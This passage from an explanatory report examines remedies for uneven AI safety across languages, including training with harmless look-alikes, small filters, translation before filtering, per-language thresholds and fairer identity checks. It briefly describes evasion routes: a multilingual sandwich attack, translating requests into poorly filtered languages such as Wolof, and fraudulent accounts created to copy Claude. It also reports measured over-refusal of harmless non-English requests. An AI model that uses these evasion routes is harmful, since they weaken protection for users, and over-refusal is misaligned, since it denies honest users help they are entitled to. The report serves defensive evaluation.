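Another difficulty is deciding who speaks for a community. Lucas and colleagues themselves cite a finding by Freedom House, a US organisation that monitors civil liberties, that at least 22 countries require platforms to use automated moderation to remove disfavoured speech. Such governments could present their lists of forbidden topics as local definitions of harm. Even without government pressure, a religious majority might consider a minority's teachings harmful, and a panel of respected local men might give little weight to women's privacy.

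Leaving the decision to the companies doesn't avoid this problem, since nobody in Kano chose them either. Involving local people also has a practical benefit that doesn't depend on decolonial theory. Llama gave harmful help more often when a Hausa request named something local than when it was an ordinary translation. People who know the local groups and insults are more likely to think of such requests and to recognise when a model has refused something harmless.

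Lucas and colleagues apply the argument to model outputs, but it is also relevant to access. An aid organisation in Kampala might trust a United Nations refugee certificate, which OpenAI doesn't accept, more than a worn national ID card, and it would know which local forgeries to look for. OpenAI has a legitimate claim to a say in the decision because it would still have to deal with the consequences of a false certificate, but the refugee currently has no say.

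## What narrows the gap without weakening protection?

A good remedy reduces help with harmful requests without blocking more harmless ones or turning away more honest users. The best-tested remedy is extra safety training that pairs harmful requests with similar harmless ones. It greatly reduced help with harmful requests across dozens of languages, but it also made one of the four models tested much more likely to refuse harmless requests outside English. Setting separate filter thresholds for each language can also help if the filter works reasonably well in that language. AI companies have published almost nothing on fairer access checks, and the evidence on those comes mostly from banks and government ID schemes.

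### Training with harmless look-alikes

Neuwinger and colleagues built part of MSafeTemp for training. They fine-tuned four small models on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Ordinary instructions made up about three quarters of the training mix. The researchers then applied DPO, a form of preference training that needs no reward model. Each model answered the same requests several times, and the training favoured its refusals of harmful requests and its helpful answers to harmless ones.

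The table shows averages across the 60 HarmBench languages, in percent. The last two columns are scores on school-level maths problems.

| Model | Harmful help, before | Harmful help, after both stages | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, after fine-tuning | Harmless refused, after both stages | Maths, before | Maths, after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 | 63.3 | 51.4 |
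| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 | 1.3 | 23.2 | 13.5 | 6.0 | 80.2 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 | 84.0 | 68.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 | 83.0 | 76.2 |

After the training, both Apertus models gave less harmful help and refused fewer harmless requests. Llama gave far less harmful help and refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Olmo's harmful help also fell sharply, but in languages other than English its over-refusal rate rose sevenfold, to one harmless request in five. Its over-refusal rate in English stayed at about 10%, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the increase.

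Some of these refusals may be mild. When a second AI judge counted only full refusals, most of the over-refusal after fine-tuning disappeared, because the models had often given partial or hedged answers. That check covered Apertus-8B and Llama but not Olmo.

All four models lost between 7 and 16 points in maths. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the ordinary instructions in their training mix partly caused the loss. If so, a company that added the safety examples to its own, better mix might avoid much of it, but the researchers didn't test this.

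The training also worked in 16 languages that were in the test but not in the training data. Afterward, the rates of harmful help in those languages were at most 1.2 points higher than in the trained languages. The 16 included Hausa and Zulu, so a company may not need safety examples in every language it serves. The result is an average, though, so one of the languages could still have done poorly.

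Harmless look-alikes matter because a model learns whatever distinguishes requests it should refuse from those it should answer. If nearly every short request starting with "Write" or "Explain" in the safety data is paired with a refusal, the model can learn to refuse short requests. Neuwinger and colleagues noticed this pattern in their data and added about 25,000 short harmless requests to break it. For Apertus-8B, about 91% of the preference pairs concerned harmless requests, which probably explains why over-refusal fell at that stage. Most harmful requests produced no pair because the fine-tuned model never gave harmful help with them.

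Training can also reduce garbled answers. Azime and colleagues fine-tuned small models on their African-language requests, pairing safe requests with helpful answers and unsafe ones with refusals. Tiny Aya Earth's safety score in the African languages rose from 50.3 to 68.7, and its language quality score rose from 35.3 to 47.3. AfriqueQwen3.5 4B gained more on both measures, but its score for cultural understanding fell from 58.2 to 47.8. When the researchers trained AfriqueQwen to label each request as safe or unsafe before answering, its safety score was 38.5, well below its score before fine-tuning.

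Safety training can have greater downsides in some languages than in others, even when the translations are about equally good. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measured these downsides in six languages and found that translation quality varied far too little to explain the differences.

### Is training in English enough?

Safety training in English alone would be much cheaper. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested whether it works in 12 European languages. They started with two versions of Llama 3.1 with the refusal direction removed. Before training, the smaller version gave harmful help on 59% of requests on average, and the larger on 68%.

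The results depended on the size of the model. After English-only training, the 70-billion-parameter version still gave harmful help on 9.1% of requests in the six languages with less text, and on 19.8% in Slovenian. Training equally on all 12 languages reduced the average to 0.8%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, English-only training led to less harmful help than training on all 12 languages (3.3% against 6.0%) and used one twelfth as many examples. But it made the smaller model much less likely to reply in the user's language. The share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, so a Slovak speaker, for example, would often have got a safe answer in English.

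Every preferred answer in this training was a refusal, and the main results don't include an over-refusal rate. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so the models evidently hadn't begun refusing everything, but exam questions don't resemble harmful requests, so they are a weak test of over-refusal. The six languages are also much better resourced than Hausa, and Polish and Czech in particular have large amounts of digital text.

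### Small filters for African languages

Retraining a model takes computing power that few developers in Kano could afford; Neuwinger and colleagues used 128 high-end chips. A small filter is more realistic. Azime and colleagues trained one with 270 million parameters on their African-language and English requests. It is an encoder, a model that labels text rather than generating it, so it runs quickly on modest hardware. *Opir* (2026) reports that encoders smaller than this one process texts of moderate length in under 10 milliseconds, a delay too short for users to notice.

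Azime and colleagues describe their filter as competitive with ShieldGemma 9B, which is more than 30 times larger, but ShieldGemma did little better than random guessing in the African languages. The researchers give the small filter's results as a combined F1 score, so a developer can't tell how many harmless questions it would block. The filter still did better in English than in the African languages. Both its training and test requests came from the same model, Grok, so real farmers' questions could be harder.

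Harmless look-alikes are also useful for training filters. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter for 46 languages, including Hausa, Yoruba and Somali, whose developers translated each harmful example together with a harmless counterpart. A filter trained on both kinds of text in Amharic, for example, should be less likely to treat Amharic script itself as a sign of danger. *LionGuard 2* (2025) attributes part of its filter's success to similar look-alikes from Singapore. The filter did only moderately well in Tamil, for which its developers had less data.

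A cheaper approach is to train on a few well-resourced languages and rely on their similarity to others. *CREST* (2025) grouped 100 languages into clusters and trained on 13 well-resourced ones from those clusters. This should work better for Belarusian, which is close to Russian, than for Hausa, whose nearest well-resourced relative, Arabic, is distant.

Azime and colleagues also built a classifier that detects refusals. It scored above 90 F1 in both English and the African languages, while an existing detector scored below 70. A provider could use such a tool to count refusals in Hausa cheaply. But its input includes the request as well as the answer, and in its training data every unsafe request came with a refusal and every safe one with a helpful answer. The detector could therefore have learned to classify by the request alone. It would then miss refusals of harmless requests, which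 matter most here. Testing it on a few hundred wrongly refused questions would show whether it does.

### Translating before filtering

A company could translate each Hausa request into English and use its best English filter, instead of training a filter in Hausa. Azime and colleagues found that most filters did better when the same requests were in English, which suggests how much this approach could help if the translation were perfect.

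Real translators fall well short of that. In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) trained a translator for 132 languages and passed its output to an English filter with 3 billion parameters. The system was 97.2% accurate in English and averaged 70.4% across all the languages. It reached about 66% in Amharic, 56% in Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi, and 54% in Bambara, a major language of Mali. If about half the test texts were harmful, 54% is hardly better than guessing.

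Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to translation failures. They also warn that the system may miss slang and culturally specific harm. It did better than Llama Guard 3 against one kind of attack, which hides a harmful question between two harmless ones in other languages. It classified 83 of 100 such prompts correctly, compared with 62 for Llama Guard 3.

Translation also adds delay. X-Guard has to write a full translation and then several sentences of reasoning before it gives a verdict, while an encoder produces a label in one step. The better accuracy may justify the delay for a language with a good translator, but translation would protect almost nobody who uses Bambara.

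### A threshold for each language

Changing a filter's threshold is easier than replacing the filter. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, show why the same threshold can produce very different results across languages. They tested an open toxicity classifier that flags any text scoring above 0.5. Its typical score for harmless text was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese.

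Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, tested a method for setting thresholds that decides which items need a person. They used news topics and the sentiment of tweets in African languages, not safety filters, but the arithmetic carries over. The developer chooses a maximum share of wrong automatic labels, α, and collects *n* examples with known answers. For each example she calculates

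score = 1 − (probability the filter gave to the correct label)

She then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position *k*, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

Suppose she has 99 Hausa examples and accepts 10% wrong labels. Then *k* is 90. If the 90th score is 0.7, she keeps every label that the filter gives a probability of at least 0.3. If the filter rates a question 95% likely to be safe, she keeps only the label "safe" and the question goes through. If it rates the question 60% likely to be safe, she keeps both labels, and a person or a stronger model decides.

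With one threshold for 16 languages, this step kept the correct label 90.2% of the time on average, as intended, but only 77.5% of the time in Somali. Separate thresholds brought every language to between 89% and 91%, but they also increased the share of articles that needed human review, from 9.5% to 42.9% in Somali and from 6.6% to 10.1% across all languages. One or two hundred labelled examples per language were enough to set the thresholds.

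This method would need changing before being used for safety. If 1% of requests are harmful, a filter that lets everything through is wrong only 1% of the time and meets a 10% error limit. The developer would have to set separate error limits for harmful and harmless requests. That takes at least 100 harmful examples, and finding them would mean reading about 10,000 real requests. Paying Hausa speakers to write some would be quicker, though invented requests may differ from real ones.

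A chatbot user also won't wait for a human reviewer. Vangala and Navya suggest that doubtful cases could go to a larger model instead. The small filter would decide the easy cases, and the developer would pay to run the larger model only on the rest. The large commercial models that Azime and colleagues tested were much better than dedicated filters at recognising unsafe requests in African languages.

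Adjusting a filter's threshold can't make it reliable in a language where it can't tell harmful text from harmless text. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often filters scored a hateful statement above a similar but harmless one, a test on which guessing would be right 50% of the time. PolyGuard was right 87% of the time in English, 59% in Arabic and 54% in Hindi written in Latin letters. A larger model didn't solve the problem. The average across nine languages was 65% for the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and 81% for the version with 8 billion parameters, but Arabic rose only from 55% to 59% and Hindi stayed at 54%.

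These guardrail models were built to judge requests to chatbots, so testing them on hate speech is somewhat unfair. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops competing ways to detect harm, but they didn't test its products, and they released their code.

### Fairer access checks

AI companies have published no trials of alternative documents, human appeals or local payment methods, but banks and governments have tried versions of all three.

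India's national ID scheme, Aadhaar, let people without documents enrol if an approved "introducer" vouched for them. By 2015 only about 219,000 of the 835 million people enrolled, or 0.03%, had used this route. Either almost everyone already had some document, or few people knew about introducers or could find one. An AI company could similarly let universities, hospitals or aid organisations vouch for applicants. This would carry some risk, because educational accounts were among the most common routes for creating false Claude accounts. The company could limit what a vouched-for account can do at first and drop any organisation that vouches for fraudsters.

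Nigeria has tried matching identity checks to risk. In 2013 its central bank allowed basic accounts that required a photograph and personal details but no ID document, with limits on deposits and balances. In December 2023 it told banks to require a bank verification number or national identity number for these accounts too. Regulators can remove low-risk tiers when they become more worried about fraud. Limits on each account may also work less well for AI than for banking, since attackers can spread their traffic over many accounts, as the companies that copied Claude did.

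Appeals to a human reviewer can fix individual mistakes, but only if the company employs enough reviewers. During the pandemic, many US states used the firm ID.me to check the identities of people who claimed unemployment benefits. People the software rejected could speak to a person by video. Records released by two congressional committees in 2022 showed that average waits exceeded four hours in 14 states in April 2021. An applicant in Lilongwe with an expensive or unreliable connection could not stay online that long. A form that accepts a new photo and promises an answer within a few days would suit her better.

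Some applicants may already have a legal right to an appeal. Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023, like European law, lets people ask for human intervention when a purely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It is unclear whether losing access to an AI model counts as such an effect.

Accepting local payment methods looks like the easiest improvement. Google's app store accepts M-PESA in Kenya, so a large American company can evidently take mobile money directly. Kenyan operators also have to register customers' identities, so a mobile money payment gives the provider some evidence of who is paying. That evidence is weaker in countries such as Tanzania, where many people use a SIM in someone else's name.

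AI companies already offer some users a weaker model instead of refusing outright. Anthropic does this for requests that its filters flag, and OpenAI lets people who fail its identity check keep the models they had. People blocked by mistake lose less this way, and attackers gain nothing as long as the weaker model can't help them do serious damage. This narrows the gap between languages only if the weaker model also writes Hausa well. A provider could test this by sending a few hundred harmless Hausa questions to both models and having Hausa speakers compare the answers.

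### What a provider would publish

Outsiders can't judge any of these remedies without figures for each language and country. The table lists the minimum figures a provider would need to publish, each with the number of cases behind it.

| Control | Mistakes that burden honest users | Mistakes that weaken protection | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, by language | Share of harmless requests refused | Share of harmful requests that get harmful help | Share of answers that are garbled or in the wrong language |
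| Filter, by language and script | Share of harmless requests blocked or sent to a weaker model | Share of harmful requests let through | The threshold |
| Identity check, by country and type of document | Share of genuine applicants rejected | Share of test impostors accepted | Share who give up, and share who succeed on retry or appeal |

To learn which rejected applicants were genuine, a company could ask trained staff to review a random sample of rejections from each country, much as trained staff reviewed every transaction in the US government's test.

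A comparison of many languages will always have a worst one, so each language needs enough test cases to tell a real difference from chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages that all had a true error rate of 10%. With 100 test cases per language, the best and worst languages differed by 9.2 percentage points on average by chance. They calculate that about 200 cases per language would usually reveal a language with an error rate 10 points higher than the others, and about 800 would reveal a 5-point difference. Leading models make fewer errors, so differences between languages are harder to detect. By the standard formula, telling a 2% error rate from a 1% one takes roughly 2,300 cases per language.

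Those cases also need to be independent. In Sabadin and colleagues' tests, about 140 hateful statements per language came from only about 20 sentence patterns, which made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would have been for unrelated cases. A company that tests 800 variations on 20 Hausa questions learns less than it would from 800 unrelated questions.

People who know the language need to write or check the test requests and read a sample of the answers. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting requests to local culture, repeating the tests, and flagging borderline answers for human review. They found that models tended to avoid direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a blunt "no" would seem impolite. A tool that counts phrases such as "I can't help" would miss many indirect refusals.

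The best argument against publishing is that a list of weak languages would help attackers. If a provider announced that its filter misses 40% of harmful requests in Wolof, some people would start translating their requests into Wolof. But anyone with access to the model can discover that weakness with a few dozen attempts, while a Wolof-speaking developer may have no budget for testing. A reasonable compromise would be to give regulators and independent evaluators the figures immediately and publish them after the company has had a few months to fix the worst gaps. Over-refusal and identity rejection rates would help attackers much less, so there is little reason to delay publishing them.

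### What existing rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires almost none of this. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its transparency chapter, they document the general characteristics of their training data, including the languages covered, and give this to regulators on request. Its safety chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, requires companies to assess severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to test whether their safeguards can be bypassed. A weakness in a model's Hausa safeguards could matter under that rule if attackers could exploit it. But the code doesn't require companies to report error rates by language, and it sets no limit on wrongful refusals or failed identity checks.

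The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms, such as the largest social networks, to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. The rule covers Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but not Hausa, which has far more, or Arabic, which millions of people in the EU speak.
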